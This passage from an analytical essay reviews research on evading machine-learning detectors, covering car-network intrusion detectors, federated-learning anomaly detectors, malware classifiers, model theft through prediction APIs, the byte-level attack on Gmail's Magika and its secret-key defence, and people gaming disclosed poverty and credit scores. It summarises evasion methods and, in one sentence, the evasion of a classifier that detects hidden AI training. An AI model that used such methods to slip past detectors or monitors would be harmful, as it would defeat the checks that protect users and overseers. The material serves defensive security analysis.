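Few of these experiments measure what an owner gains by hiding the features, because most give them to the evader. Cars offer a partial test. The components of a modern car exchange messages over a shared network, the CAN bus, and manufacturers often keep secret which bits of a message carry which signal. Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) got around this secrecy in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* by sorting the bits according to how they change over time. The sorting was good enough to use in building both detectors and attacks.

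A car's CAN bus has no authentication, so an intruder who controls one component can send false sensor readings or commands. Intrusion detectors look for messages that don't fit the normal traffic. Longari and colleagues attacked six of these detectors, using two sets of recordings from real cars. They added five kinds of simulated attack to the first set, which covered more than two hours of driving. They used two kinds of attack from the second set, both carried out on a car in operation.

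Researchers compared three evaders. The first had the detector itself. The second had its training data but didn't know its design, and the third had neither and trained a substitute on separate data. Each evader tried three algorithms for disguising malicious messages. For the evader with the detector, these reduced the share of malicious messages detected by an average of 7.8, 20.1 and 30.9 percentage points, respectively. The reductions were 0.8, 5.7 and 10.4 points for the evader with only the training data, and 2.0, 5.2 and 10.4 points for the evader with neither.

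The table gives the average share of malicious messages each detector caught. The no-evasion column is a plain average of the rates Longari and colleagues report for the seven attacks.

| Detector | No evasion | Evader has the detector | Evader has its training data | Evader has neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network that checks one message at a time | 55% | 35% | 52% | 51% |
| CANdito, which tries to reconstruct 40 messages at once | 76% | 71% | 72% | 73% |
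| Four networks that predict the next message | 69–71% | 45–49% | 62–64% | 62–64% |

For the four predictors, keeping the model secret prevented about 70 percent of the loss. But the choice of detector mattered more than secrecy. CANdito caught 71 percent of malicious messages from an evader who had a copy of it, while none of the others caught more than 64 percent from an evader who had nothing. Its alarms were also correct more often than those of any of the predictors. On these averages, a carmaker would do better to publish CANdito than to keep one of the others secret. A skilled evader would beat the averages, because they include evasion algorithms that achieved very little.

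Longari and colleagues concluded that an evader with the training data is closer to one who knows nothing than to one who has the model. Their detailed figures support this less well than their averages do. In the simulated attack that gradually changes one signal, having the training data nearly doubled the second algorithm's effect. Averaged over all pairings of substitute and detector, the algorithm reduced detection by about 40 points with the detector, 14 with the training data and 7.5 with neither.

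The overall averages are equal partly because of another simulated attack, which lowers a signal to its minimum. In some tests of that attack, the predictors' catch rate appears to be 12 to 17 points higher when the evader has the training data, even though the evader's average change rounds to zero. That difference looks more like the result of a mismatched baseline than an effect of the evasion. Having the exact model also helps the evader in most of the other attacks, so that finding is the safer of the two.

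Another, simpler reason the training data added little is that the evader without it had data almost as good, from another part of the same recordings. Where outsiders can't collect similar data, as with police files, leaked training data could help an evader far more than it did here.

The two recorded attacks show that such results can vary greatly from one attack to another. For one, a substitute based on the simple network lowered detection from 100 to 15 percent for five of the six detectors, whether or not the evader had the training data. For the other, the same kind of substitute lowered detection to 17 percent or less when the evader had the detector's training data, but had no effect without it.

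### The learning algorithm

The car experiment also included evaders whose substitute happened to have the right design but was trained on different data. This comes close to testing what publishing the algorithm gives away. Longari and colleagues saw no noticeable advantage from the matching design. In a simulated attack with random values, for example, one substitute reduced detection by 21 points for a predictor of the same design and by 19 to 23 points for the other three. The exact model reduced it by 60 points. The exception was the attack with the doubtful baseline, where a matching design helped a great deal.

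Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VTarbel*, reached a similar result about the algorithm, but in a setting where keeping the model secret didn't protect it. They studied vertical federated learning, in which organisations that hold different facts about the same people train a joint model without exchanging raw data. A bank and a phone company might assess credit risk this way. Each organisation runs its part of the model on its own data and sends on the result. One of them holds the correct answers, makes the final decision, and uses an anomaly detector to reject suspicious inputs.

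The evader is one of the other organisations that hold data. It might want the joint model to classify a risky borrower as safe. It can't see the anomaly detector or the final part of the model, but it receives the decisions, as every participant does. It behaves honestly for a while and uses the decisions to train one substitute for the joint model and another for the anomaly detector. It then uses the two substitutes to work out what changes to make.

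Tan and colleagues tested whether such an evader benefits from knowing which of two types of anomaly detector the defender uses. The success rate is the share of all items that get the label the evader wants.

| Data and model | Detector 1, type known | Detector 1, type unknown | Detector 2, type known | Detector 2, type unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images, simple network | 89.9% | 89.2% | 89.5% | 86.9% |
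| Photographs, VGG13 | 89.1% | 88.2% | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| Photographs, ResNet18 | 90.3% | 88.3% | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| Short questions, DistilBERT | 91.0% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 91.0% |

Evaders who didn't know the detector's type did at most 2.6 points worse than those who did, and in two of the eight comparisons they did slightly better. Tan and colleagues call the evader who knows the type "white-box", although that evader never has the detector's parameters. The comparison therefore measures how much an evader gains when the owner names the algorithm, which is close to nothing.

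This evader had several advantages that an outsider lacks, which expl
 why it succeeded about 90 percent of the time without the model when Longari's evaders gained so little. It held half of the features and one trained part of the joint model, and it saw every decision, including rejections. When Tan and colleagues gave it a smaller share of the features, both of its substitutes became less accurate and its success rate fell. The data were also ordinary test sets of pictures and text, so the evader could change its inputs quite freely without having to make sure that a crime still worked.

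For comparison, they ran an older attack whose evader had the parameters of the final part of the model and could see the other side's raw data. On the clothing images, it succeeded 98 percent of the time without an anomaly detector and 16 percent with one. A rough copy of the detector helped the evader more than exact knowledge of the model it protected, because the older attack changed its inputs so much that they looked abnormal.

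Another of their experiments comes close to measuring what an evader gains from knowing the threshold. In one case, the owner makes the anomaly detector so strict that it would reject about 70 percent of its own training examples, instead of the usual 5 percent. An evader who expects the usual threshold succeeds 29 percent of the time, and one who prepares for the strict threshold succeeds 62 percent of the time. But no owner could run a useful service with so strict a threshold. When the owner uses the usual threshold, an evader who prepares for the strict one still succeeds 76 percent of the time, so someone who doesn't know the threshold can prepare for the strict one with a moderate loss of success.

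### Why attacks transfer

A substitute doesn't have to be a good copy of the secret model. It only has to point the evader in roughly the right direction. Suppose a detector adds up weighted features, with a list of weights w, and the evader can change the features by a total distance of ε. An evader who knows the weights moves directly against them and lowers the score by ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights treated as an arrow. An evader with a substitute moves against the substitute's weights instead, and lowers the score by

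ε‖w‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two arrows.

The word filter described earlier has weights of 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0. Suppose an evader's substitute has weights of 1.5, 2.0 and −0.5, so that every weight is off by half a point and the two most suspicious words are in the wrong order. The cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights is still about 0.95. If the evader could change the features by any amount, the substitute would give about 95 percent of the benefit of having the actual model.

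Real evaders have less freedom, and limits on what they can change can make a substitute either as good as the model or worthless. For example, a fraudster who has to keep "wire" and "urgent" can only add "meeting". The substitute is then useful only if it correctly gives "meeting" a negative weight, and the accuracy of its other weights doesn't matter.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, extended this reasoning to nonlinear models. They replaced the fixed weights with the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to an input raises the model's error fastest. They tested this on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware. Their evader knew the features but not the training data or the type of classifier, and couldn't send queries.

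In laboratory tests, three things determined whether an attack built on a substitute model also worked on the secret one. The first was how sensitive the secret model is to small changes in its input. An owner can reduce this sensitivity during training, which protects the model against evaders whether or not they have a copy. The second was how closely the gradients of the two models align, which for linear models depends on the angle between their weights. The third was how much the substitute's error surface varies. A complicated substitute has many small dips that reflect accidents of its training data, and an attack that relies on one of them may fail because the secret model has no dip there.

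For that reason, simpler models usually make better substitutes. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF malware detectors, likewise recommends that attackers work on a substitute with a smoother score and then test the result on the real detector. The car experiment partly fits this pattern. CANdito was the most complex of the six networks and the worst substitute. When an evader with the training data used CANdito to attack the other detectors, they caught slightly more malicious messages on average than before. But the simplest network was also a weaker substitute than the predictors, so a substitute can presumably be too simple.

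Evaders can also compensate for a poor substitute model by moving their attacks further past the decision boundary. Demontis and colleagues had their evader make the substitute as confident as possible in the wrong answer, instead of stopping just across the boundary. Such attacks transfer better but need more changes. An evader who has the real model can avoid those extra changes, which matters little to a spammer adding words but much more to someone whose attack stops working if it changes too much.

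### The trained model

The largest gap in success between evaders with and without the model comes from a study of Windows malware, which changes so quickly that owners have to keep retraining their detectors. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested a detector that adapts every month to a small number of newly labelled files. An attacker who had the model evaded detection with every file in all five months tested. An attacker who could only obtain the model's scores evaded detection with an average of 12.9 percent of files.

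The two attackers worked under different constraints, so the 87-point difference can't be attributed to secrecy alone. The detector converts each program into an image and classifies the image. The attacker with the model could change every pixel slightly, even though the resulting image might not correspond to a working program. The attacker without the model had to change actual programs and keep them running.

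The detector also accounts for part of the gap. Li and colleagues ran the same black-box attack on MalConv, an older detector that reads a program's raw bytes, and it succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Keeping MalConv's parameters secret could therefore have protected at most a tenth of the files. Li and colleagues suggest that their own detector's neural network dampens the attack because it learned from ordinary pictures to respond mainly to overall patterns, while the attack alters only a few small areas of the image.

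The black-box figure may also be too low. To compare nine versions of the detector fairly, the attacks were limited to files that all nine had caught. That left the most obvious malware, and a borderline file would presumably be easier to disguise.

Owners can also train a detector on examples disguised by pixel changes. This reduced the success rate of the attacker who had the model from 100 to 3.2 percent, and the detector still caught 67 percent of undisguised malware, down from 70 percent. But when the attacker made pixel changes four times as large as those in the training examples, the success rate rose to 76 percent. Training on disguised programs reduced the black-box attacker's success rate from 12.9 to 5.1 percent but gave no protection against pixel changes. An owner who publishes a hardened model therefore relies on having anticipated the right attack, while hiding the model relies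 on a similar guess about what evaders can work out for themselves.

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari reported that an evader given the internals of a classifier that detects hidden AI training escaped it in up to 94 percent of cases, and that retraining restored much of the detection.

### Query access

If a model answers questions from outsiders, its owner may disclose the parameters without publishing anything. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) how cheaply outsiders could copy a model from its answers. They trained models on public data in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, two companies that ran models for customers, and then tried to reconstruct them as an outsider would.

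| Service and type of model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, logistic regression on handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon, logistic regression on census-type data | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML, decision tree on credit data | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML, decision tree on survey data | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

In all four cases, the copy matched the original on every input tested. BigML charged between 10 cents and 5 dollars for 1,000 queries, so the largest of these attacks would have cost at most about 20 dollars.

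The copies were so exact because the services returned precise probabilities. Anyone who knows the probability p that a logistic regression returned can work back to the weighted sum behind it:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + β

Here x is the input, w the weights and β a constant that sets the threshold. Each answer gives one linear equation. A model with d features has d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for them, or four for the three-word filter.

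An owner can make a model harder to copy by returning only the verdict, without probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues then had to use other methods, one of them a generalisation of Lowd and Meek's attack on linear classifiers. Their copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99 percent of possible inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. The extra queries would hardly matter against a service that sells predictions by the million, but they would be a serious obstacle if each query were a payment that might get the evader's card blocked.

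More recent attacks use queries without trying to copy the whole model. In the malware study, the black-box attacker used the detector's scores to choose among changes to one program at a time. In the federated learning study, the evader learned from 900 to 1,100 decisions on a collection of 10,000 images, and needed only 60 on a collection of 554 short questions. Additional decisions helped less and less. On one set of photographs, the substitute for the joint model was 86.2 percent accurate when trained on decisions for a tenth of the images, and no more accurate when trained on decisions for all of them. The substitute for the anomaly detector improved noticeably as the share of decisions rose to about 30 percent, and little after that.

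A limit of several thousand queries would not have hindered Tan and colleagues' evader, which had most of what it needed after the first thousand. To be useful, a limit has to stop an evader early, while it is still learning a lot from each answer. An organisation that takes part in the system every day will often exceed such a limit through ordinary business.

### What the experiments leave out

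An evader gains nothing by getting past a detector if the attack no longer works. Longari and colleagues compared their disguised signals with the originals and found that some of the successful ones were almost identical to normal traffic. These signals escaped detection because they did practically nothing to the car. The detection rates include them as successes and so overstate what the evader gained.

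The algorithms were also too slow to disguise messages while the car was running. Longari and colleagues therefore tested whether an intruder could prepare a sequence in advance and send it when the traffic was suitable. This worked well for two of the twelve message types. For the other ten, suitable moments were rare, so even an intruder with a perfect copy of the detector might have to wait a long time to send the sequence.

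Experiments usually test a model on its own, but most owners have other safeguards. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, point out that a person would find some published adversarial images suspicious at a glance, and that many studies ignore conventional defences such as encryption. They accept that an attacker may learn everything about a classifier, but think it less likely that the attacker also knows everything about a separate detector protecting it. The federated learning study weakens that argument somewhat, because its evader built a usable copy of the detector using only the detector's decisions. This objection doesn't apply to a safeguard whose decisions the evader never sees, such as an analyst who reviews cases afterwards.

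Evaders can also succeed without knowing a detector's parameters. In tests, the undefended malware detector missed about 30 percent of malware that nobody had disguised to evade it. In each month of the data, between 27 and 50 percent of the malware families had not appeared the month before. A criminal who can buy or write something new may not need the detector's parameters. Publishing them would help evaders most where ordinary offences are easy to detect and hard to vary.

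The experiments count changes, queries and percentage points, but not the hours or skill that an evasion takes. Their evaders are researchers who already have suitable data and know how to train a substitute. A published model would make the biggest difference to people who couldn't have built a substitute themselves, especially if someone else turned the model into a tool for them. The experiments can't show how many such people there are, because they only test experts.

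## A direct test at Gmail: a published file classifier and its private replacement

In 2025, researchers, most of them at Google, measured how much a published model helps someone evade detection at Gmail, and how much a private replacement reduces that help. The model was Magika, a neural network that identifies file types. Gmail runs it on its own servers, so Google could easily have kept it secret, but it published the model and its parameters in February 2024. Google's *Magika* (2024) explains that the company hoped to help other software identify files and to give researchers a reliable tool.

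### A public model in front of the scanners

Thorough malware scanners are slow, and many handle only one type of file, so a mail provider can't run all of them on every attachment. Gmail first runs a fast check for known malware. If that finds nothing, Magika and some older tools identify the attachment's type, and Gmail passes it to a scanner for that type.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end, and gives a probability for each of 113 file types. It is about 99 percent accurate on test files. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Magika*, estimate that it sends office-document scanners several million files a day that they would otherwise not have checked.

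Magika identifies each file's type, which determines whether the file goes to a specialised scanner. It doesn't flag files itself, so it isn't a detection model. An evader who gets Magika to misclassify a file can keep it from reaching the scanner, which would be much harder to fool. Keeping the scanner secret therefore does little good if the model that routes files to it is published.

Fratantonio and colleagues at Google warned that because the model was public, attackers might find small changes to a file that would mislead it, and that making it resistant to such changes would take significant work. Gmail still added Magika to its existing tools because it recognised many important file types more accurately than those tools did.

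### Misleading Magika with a few bytes

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) carried out the attack that the earlier paper had warned about. They suspected that Gmail was using the public version of Magika, and confirmed it by sending files through Gmail and comparing the results. The parameters were the same, so anyone who downloaded Magika had white-box access to the production model.

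To attack Magika, the researchers calculated which bytes in a file most influenced its output, tried different values for them, kept the change that brought it closest to a wrong classification, and repeated the process. They adapted this method from an existing attack on language models.

They tested it on 1,130 files, ten of each type. Changing five bytes was enough to mislead Magika in 90 percent of cases. Some of those changes would have broken the file, so the researchers ran a second test on seven common formats, changing only bytes that a file can do without. They then needed 13 bytes to reach 90 percent. With no limit on the number of bytes, they misled Magika every time.

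With Gmail's permission, Nasr and colleagues also sent a modified malicious file to another account of their own, and Gmail delivered it. The file had to get past Gmail's other checks as well as Magika, so the share of malware that would have got through Gmail was presumably lower than the 90 percent of files that Magika misjudged. They don't report any criminals using the attack. They note that people have very rarely used such calculations against working systems, and that the usual explanation is that easier methods exist.

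### Retraining and redesigning the model

The researchers then looked for a private version of Magika that Gmail could use while the original stayed public. In their tests, the attacker has almost exactly what an owner reveals by publishing the algorithm and keeping the model secret. The attacker knows the architecture, training code and defence method, and can collect similar training data, but doesn't have the private model's parameters or any other secret it uses. The attacker also has the public version of Magika. To play this role, the researchers collected 20 million files from GitHub, where programmers share code, and VirusTotal, which scans files for malware.

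The simplest way to make a private version is to retrain the model from a different seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. An attack developed on one substitute model misled the retrained model 35 percent of the time with ten changed bytes. Nasr and colleagues compare this with 90 percent for attackers with white-box access. Those attackers needed to change only five bytes, so the comparison somewhat understates how much retraining helped.

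Much of this protection disappeared when the attacker trained more substitutes and looked for a single change that misled all of them. Such a change probably exploits something that the substitutes and the secret model all learned from the data. Even one additional substitute helped considerably, and with enough of them, the attack was nearly as effective as one on the secret model itself.

Fratantonio and colleagues trained Magika for just under seven days on one high-end consumer graphics card. Training 512 substitutes in the same way would take one card almost ten years, or 512 cards a week. An attacker could shorten this by making fewer passes through the training data. Magika's training used 30 passes, but the model was already very accurate after the first few. One pass for each of 512 substitutes would take a single card about four months.

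Gmail could also give the private model a different architecture. Attacks from a single substitute were then less successful than when the model was only retrained, but attackers could again compensate by training several substitutes with different architectures.

A more promising idea was to hide which bytes the model reads. The private model still read 1,536 bytes in three segments, but each segment could start up to a few hundred bytes earlier or later than in the public version, and the segments could differ in length. Attacks built with a single substitute model then succeeded much less often. The researchers next trained up to 4,096 substitutes with randomly chosen positions, and attacks built with large sets of them succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

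The attackers did this without trying every possible position. Even if each segment could start at most 300 bytes earlier or later, there would be about 217 million combinations. But two models that read mostly the same bytes presumably learn much the same patterns, so a substitute that uses roughly the right positions is still useful.

Attackers could also narrow down the positions by sending test files to the private model and observing how it classified them, which reduced the number of substitutes they needed. Carlini and colleagues give the simple example of a defender who adds the same random numbers to every output. An attacker can find those numbers by subtracting the expected output from the actual one. The hidden positions are harder to work out, but they have the same weakness because they affect every answer in the same way.

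### Training the model to resist

The private model can also learn from the attack through adversarial training. Nasr and colleagues disguised files so that they misled the public Magika, then trained the private model on those files, correctly labelled, alongside ordinary ones.

This worked against attackers who changed no more bytes than the training examples did. Those who changed more soon succeeded nearly every time. The researchers could raise the limit by changing more bytes in training, but then the model did worse on ordinary files. Its accuracy fell from 99 to 97 percent when they allowed ten changed bytes, and below 90 percent when they allowed fifteen. Google's systems use Magika on hundreds of billions of files a week. If those files resembled the test set, a drop of two percentage points would add two billion mistakes per hundred billion files.

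An attacker who knows about this training can also give it to their substitutes, so Nasr and colleagues did not pursue it further.

Other researchers have had better results defending against weaker attackers. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained private image classifiers to resist attacks developed on public ones. On a large collection of photographs, their model was 62 percent accurate under the strongest of these attacks, compared with 36 percent for the best model with conventional adversarial training. On unaltered photographs, it was only about two points less accurate than an undefended model. But they assumed an attacker who couldn't train a model or send many queries, arguing that training one may take more skill and money than the attack is worth. That may be true of many criminals, but Gmail couldn't rely on it, because Magika's design was public and suitable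 training files were easy to find.

*Phantomware* (2026) reports that the malware detector MalConv caught 1,886 of 1,961 disguised programs after training on many disguised variants. The test used the same kinds of disguise as the training, so it doesn't show how well MalConv would do against a new kind. Attackers have reason to try new kinds, because resistance to one kind of change doesn't always carry over to another. When Li and colleagues trained their malware detector to resist pixel changes, it didn't become consistently better at resisting changes to the program itself.

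### Making the public model less useful

All these defences change the private model. Similarity unpairing instead changes the public one, so that attacks developed on it are less likely to work on the private one. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) developed the method in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* for companies that run a large model on their servers and put a smaller version on customers' phones. They found that attackers who had the smaller version could fool the large one with 10 to 100 times fewer queries.

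Similarity unpairing starts from a copy of the private model and trains it further, with two aims. If f is the private model and f′ the public one, the training tries to minimise

error of f′ + λ × similarity between the gradients of f and f′

The first term keeps the public model accurate. The second penalises it if the changes that would mislead it also tend to mislead the private model, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. In the previous section's formula for linear detectors, the training is meant to reduce cos θ.

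In one of Hong and colleagues' tests, this reduced the attackers' success rate from 100 to 15 percent and raised the average number of queries from 29 to about 3,400. The public model lost only about one point of accuracy. It worked less well on models compressed for phones. With a compressed model for a larger collection of photographs, attackers still succeeded 97 percent of the time.

Hong and colleagues wanted to keep the publication of a related model from making the private model easier to attack, not to protect the private model from all attacks. They point out that an owner could achieve this goal perfectly by training the public model with different data, design and code. An attacker could have trained such a model without the owner's help, so publishing it would reveal nothing about the private one. The drawback is that the owner would have to do all the work twice.

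For the same reason, unpairing couldn't do much for Gmail. It makes the public model less useful to attackers, but they can train their own substitutes. In Nasr and colleagues' study, attackers who knew about the defence used the same training method to make more models like the public one. The more models they made, the fewer bytes they had to change.

### Adding a secret key

Gmail adopted a defence that scrambles the bytes of each file with a secret key before they reach the model. It uses part of AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, a widely used cipher whose design is public. AES takes 16 bytes at a time and replaces, rearranges and mixes them in a way that depends on the key. The full cipher repeats these steps for at least ten rounds, but Gmail's private model uses only one. The model is trained on scrambled bytes from the beginning, so it learns to recognise file types in that form.

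More rounds would make the scrambled bytes too hard to learn from. In a standard round, changing one byte of a block affects four bytes of the result, and after two rounds it affects all sixteen. Small differences between files of the same type would then hide what the files have in common. One round had little effect on accuracy, but accuracy fell significantly as the researchers added more.

The researchers also had to encrypt each block separately. Cryptographers usually avoid this because identical blocks give identical results, which reveals patterns in the message. The model needs those patterns, and it became much less accurate when the researchers tried a method that makes each encrypted block depend on the one before.

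To test the defence, the researchers trained 512 substitutes with different keys and seeds and looked for changes that misled all of them. Even attacks that changed 50 bytes misled the private model only about 20 percent of the time. Some of those successes may have been ordinary model errors, because changing enough bytes at random can also mislead the model. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

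| Private version | What the owner hides, besides the parameters | What attackers achieved | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the public model | Nothing, not even the parameters | 90% with 5 changed bytes | None |
| Retrained | Random seed | 35% with 10 bytes and one substitute; close to white-box success with many | Little or none |
| Different architecture | Layout of the network | Less than against a retrained model with one substitute; more with several | Little or none |
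| Different bytes read | Positions of the segments | Above 90% with large sets of substitutes | Little or none |
| Adversarial training | Nothing more | Nearly 100% once they changed more bytes than the training examples | Down from 99% to 97%, or below 90% |
| Similarity unpairing | Nothing more | Fewer bytes needed with each additional substitute | Little or none |
| One round of AES | Key | About 20% with 50 bytes and 512 substitutes | Small |

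The comparison slightly favours AES, because the attackers had up to 4,096 substitutes when guessing which bytes the model read. But this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the attackers could change five times as many bytes against AES as in the test of the retrained model.

Researchers had tried secret keys on image classifiers years earlier. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* considered an attacker who trains a substitute with a key of their own. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) credits Tanaka and colleagues with observing that shuffling pixels with different keys can make attacks transfer less well between models, even those with the same architecture. Nasr and colleagues' contribution was to test such a key against hundreds of substitutes and deploy it in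 a large mail service.

### Why the key worked better than the seed

A random seed can be as hard to guess as a key. The attackers never guessed the retrained model's seed and didn't need to, because a model trained from any other seed learned nearly the same things. A different seed produces different parameters but has little effect on which bytes matter to the classification. A key changes the model's input, so a file change that evades detection under one key may not work under another.

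A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the gradients of any two models trained in the same way have the same length and a cosine similarity of c. If an attacker averages the gradients of N substitutes, the cosine of the angle between this average and the secret model's gradient is

c × √( N / (1 + (N − 1)c) )

This rises as N grows but never exceeds √c. If c is 0.25, one substitute gives the attacker 25 percent of the benefit of having the model, and 512 substitutes give 50 percent. If a key reduces c to 0.01, one substitute gives 1 percent and 512 give 9 percent. Even with 512 substitutes, the attacker would have to change a file about eleven times as much as someone who had the model. These values of c are invented and Magika isn't linear, but the calculation shows why training more substitutes can defeat one secret and do little against another.

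A private model trained with a published algorithm is therefore not necessarily hard to attack. To make an attack hard, the owner has to keep secret something that attackers can't guess or approximate by training their own models.

The key is also easier to replace than an ordinary trained model. If it leaked, Google would have to retrain the model with a new key, which could take several days. But Fratantonio and colleagues say that retraining can be automated, and the old key would be of little use against the new model.

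### Where the protection ends

An attacker who steals the private model along with its key can find changes that make it misclassify a file as easily as with the public Magika. The defence suits Gmail better than a company that installs its model on customers' computers, because that company would have to install the key too.

The key doesn't prevent query attacks on the private model either. Nasr and colleagues found these more successful than attacks transferred from substitute models. A mail service has to accept files from strangers, so it can't prevent queries altogether. It can limit how many files each sender submits and look for suspicious sequences of files, but an attacker may use many accounts. The test with 512 substitutes is little evidence of how well the defence would resist queries.

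Someone sending malware also has little reason to stay within a limit of 50 bytes. Research on images focuses on small changes because a person might notice large ones. Nobody looks at the bytes of an attachment, so the attacker can change 1,000 of them as long as the program still does its damage. Nasr and colleagues count bytes to compare defences, and they admit that a motivated attacker could change more.

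A single AES round may also work only for file types. Nasr and colleagues suspect that it worked because file types differ so much that a model can still tell them apart after scrambling. A spam filter has to detect much subtler differences between messages, and scrambling might hide those from the filter as well as from the spammer. The researchers recommend testing the defence on other tasks before relying on it.

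### Whether Google should have published Magika

Nasr and colleagues still defend publishing the model. They acknowledge that publication may have made attacks easier, but argue that it also let security researchers study a realistic system and develop better defences. Gmail now has a more robust classifier as a result, and they say none of the attacks they describe still work against it.

Their own study is weaker evidence for this argument than it may seem. Most of the researchers worked at Google, some had helped build Magika, and Gmail's staff gave permission and helped test and deploy the defence. Google could have asked the same people to attack an unpublished model. Openness would have mattered more if outsiders had found the problem first. Outsiders have contributed in other ways, and Fratantonio and colleagues mention more than 100 bug reports and proposed changes from people outside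 the project.

Publishing Magika is easier to defend now that Gmail uses a different version. Other users get an accurate tool, and attackers who download it apparently gain little against Gmail. In November 2025 Google released a new version that recognises more than 200 file types, and *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports over a million downloads a month. But other organisations that use the public model to route files to malware scanners are still exposed to white-box attacks, unless they train a private version too.

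The code for the defence is public, but Google keeps the key and the private model's parameters secret, and the training data are proprietary. Nasr and colleagues withheld their attack code because criminals might use it to spread malware, but universities can ask for access.

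## What happened when scoring rules were disclosed: Colombia and Kenya

In the laboratory and at Gmail, the evaders were researchers testing a detector. Economists have also studied how ordinary people responded when they learned how a scoring rule worked and could gain by beating it. The best evidence comes from a poverty score in Colombia and an experiment with phone users in Kenya. Neither rule was designed to find criminals, so the results don't apply directly to crime detection.

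### Colombia's poverty score

In the early 1990s Colombia's government began to direct more of its social spending to the poor. To identify them it set up the Census of the Poor, known as SISBEN, which municipalities carried out between 1994 and 2003. Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods and asked about housing, utilities, schooling, earnings and family members. A formula gave points for the answers and added them into a score from 0, for the poorest families, to 100. Urban families that scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance, and after 2002 several other programmes also used the score.

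The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software that calculated the scores. Each municipality decided when to hold the interviews, and its own staff processed the answers. Those staff reported to mayors, whose parties could win votes by getting more people into the programmes.

Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. In 1998 the distribution of scores showed a sharp break exactly at 47, with far more families just below the line than just above it. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) attributes the break to corruption by local politicians. Before the release, politicians had used the cruder method of holding many interviews shortly before an election. At the time, voters often believed that the interview alone made them eligible.

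In a working paper with the same title, Camacho and Conover (2010) explain that they traced the changes by recalculating the scores of about 18 million people from the recorded answers. Most matched the recorded scores, so whoever lowered the scores had usually changed the answers and let the program calculate the result. A few municipalities were less careful, including four that recorded whole-number scores the formula couldn't produce.

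Someone who has found a set of answers that gives a low score can reuse it for other families. Camacho and Conover therefore looked for families whose answers were almost identical to those of another family in the same municipality and month, and singled out the places and months with the most matches. Of the roughly 415,000 people this identified, 97 percent scored below 47, compared with half of the people in a 1993 national household survey, and 91 percent had their interviews after 1997. Individual families lying to interviewers could hardly have produced the records from one municipality, where 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods were recorded on a single day with a score of exactly 31, the same supervisor and the same data entry person.

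Innocent explanations fit the data poorly. Colombia's 1999 recession would not have clustered families' scores on one side of 47. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no reason to want a low score, and found no break in any of them.

In the six months before a mayoral election, the break was 0.18 standard deviations larger in municipalities where the previous race had been one standard deviation more competitive. Competitiveness and the size of the break were unrelated at other times. This pattern fits the idea that officials lowered scores to win votes, although the effect is modest.

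Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, in a country of 40 million, at a cost of about 7 percent of the health and social security budget. The suspiciously similar answers account for only about a seventh of those people. Calling the whole sum a loss assumes that the formula correctly identified who was poor. People at the threshold lived on about $49 a month each, adjusted for local prices, so some of the money probably went to families who needed it.

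### What the Colombian disclosure involved

The "algorithm" that reached the officials listed the features and the points for each answer, and the threshold was also known, so they had the whole decision rule. Publishing it was like publishing the word filter's weights rather than announcing that the filter uses logistic regression. The Colombian case therefore supports withholding a trained model but not withholding a learning algorithm.

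Even as evidence about trained models, the Colombian case doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure. All municipalities could learn the formula at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without access to it. Voters were also learning in those years that they needed a low score and not just an interview, which gave politicians a new reason to cheat.

Municipal staff already had the program that calculated the scores, so in principle they could have tried different answers until the score fell below 47. That would have been a query attack on a model in their own office. The timing of the break suggests that few did so before the pamphlet made this unnecessary. If so, a written rule can matter even to people who could have worked it out.

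In 2003 Colombia started a second census with a new questionnaire and a secret formula. It also restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina, which found that individuals manipulated this census too. A family can still hide a television when the formula is secret, because anyone can guess that owning one makes a household look less poor.

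### A phone app in Nairobi

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) could isolate the effect of disclosure because they chose at random who learned the scoring rule. With the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and installed an app that recorded their calls, texts, app use, battery levels and movements, but not what they said or wrote.

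Lenders in Kenya use similar apps to decide who gets a loan, and some borrowers try to manipulate them. Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. The lender had kept its model secret, but the fraudster could still submit applications and see which ones it approved.

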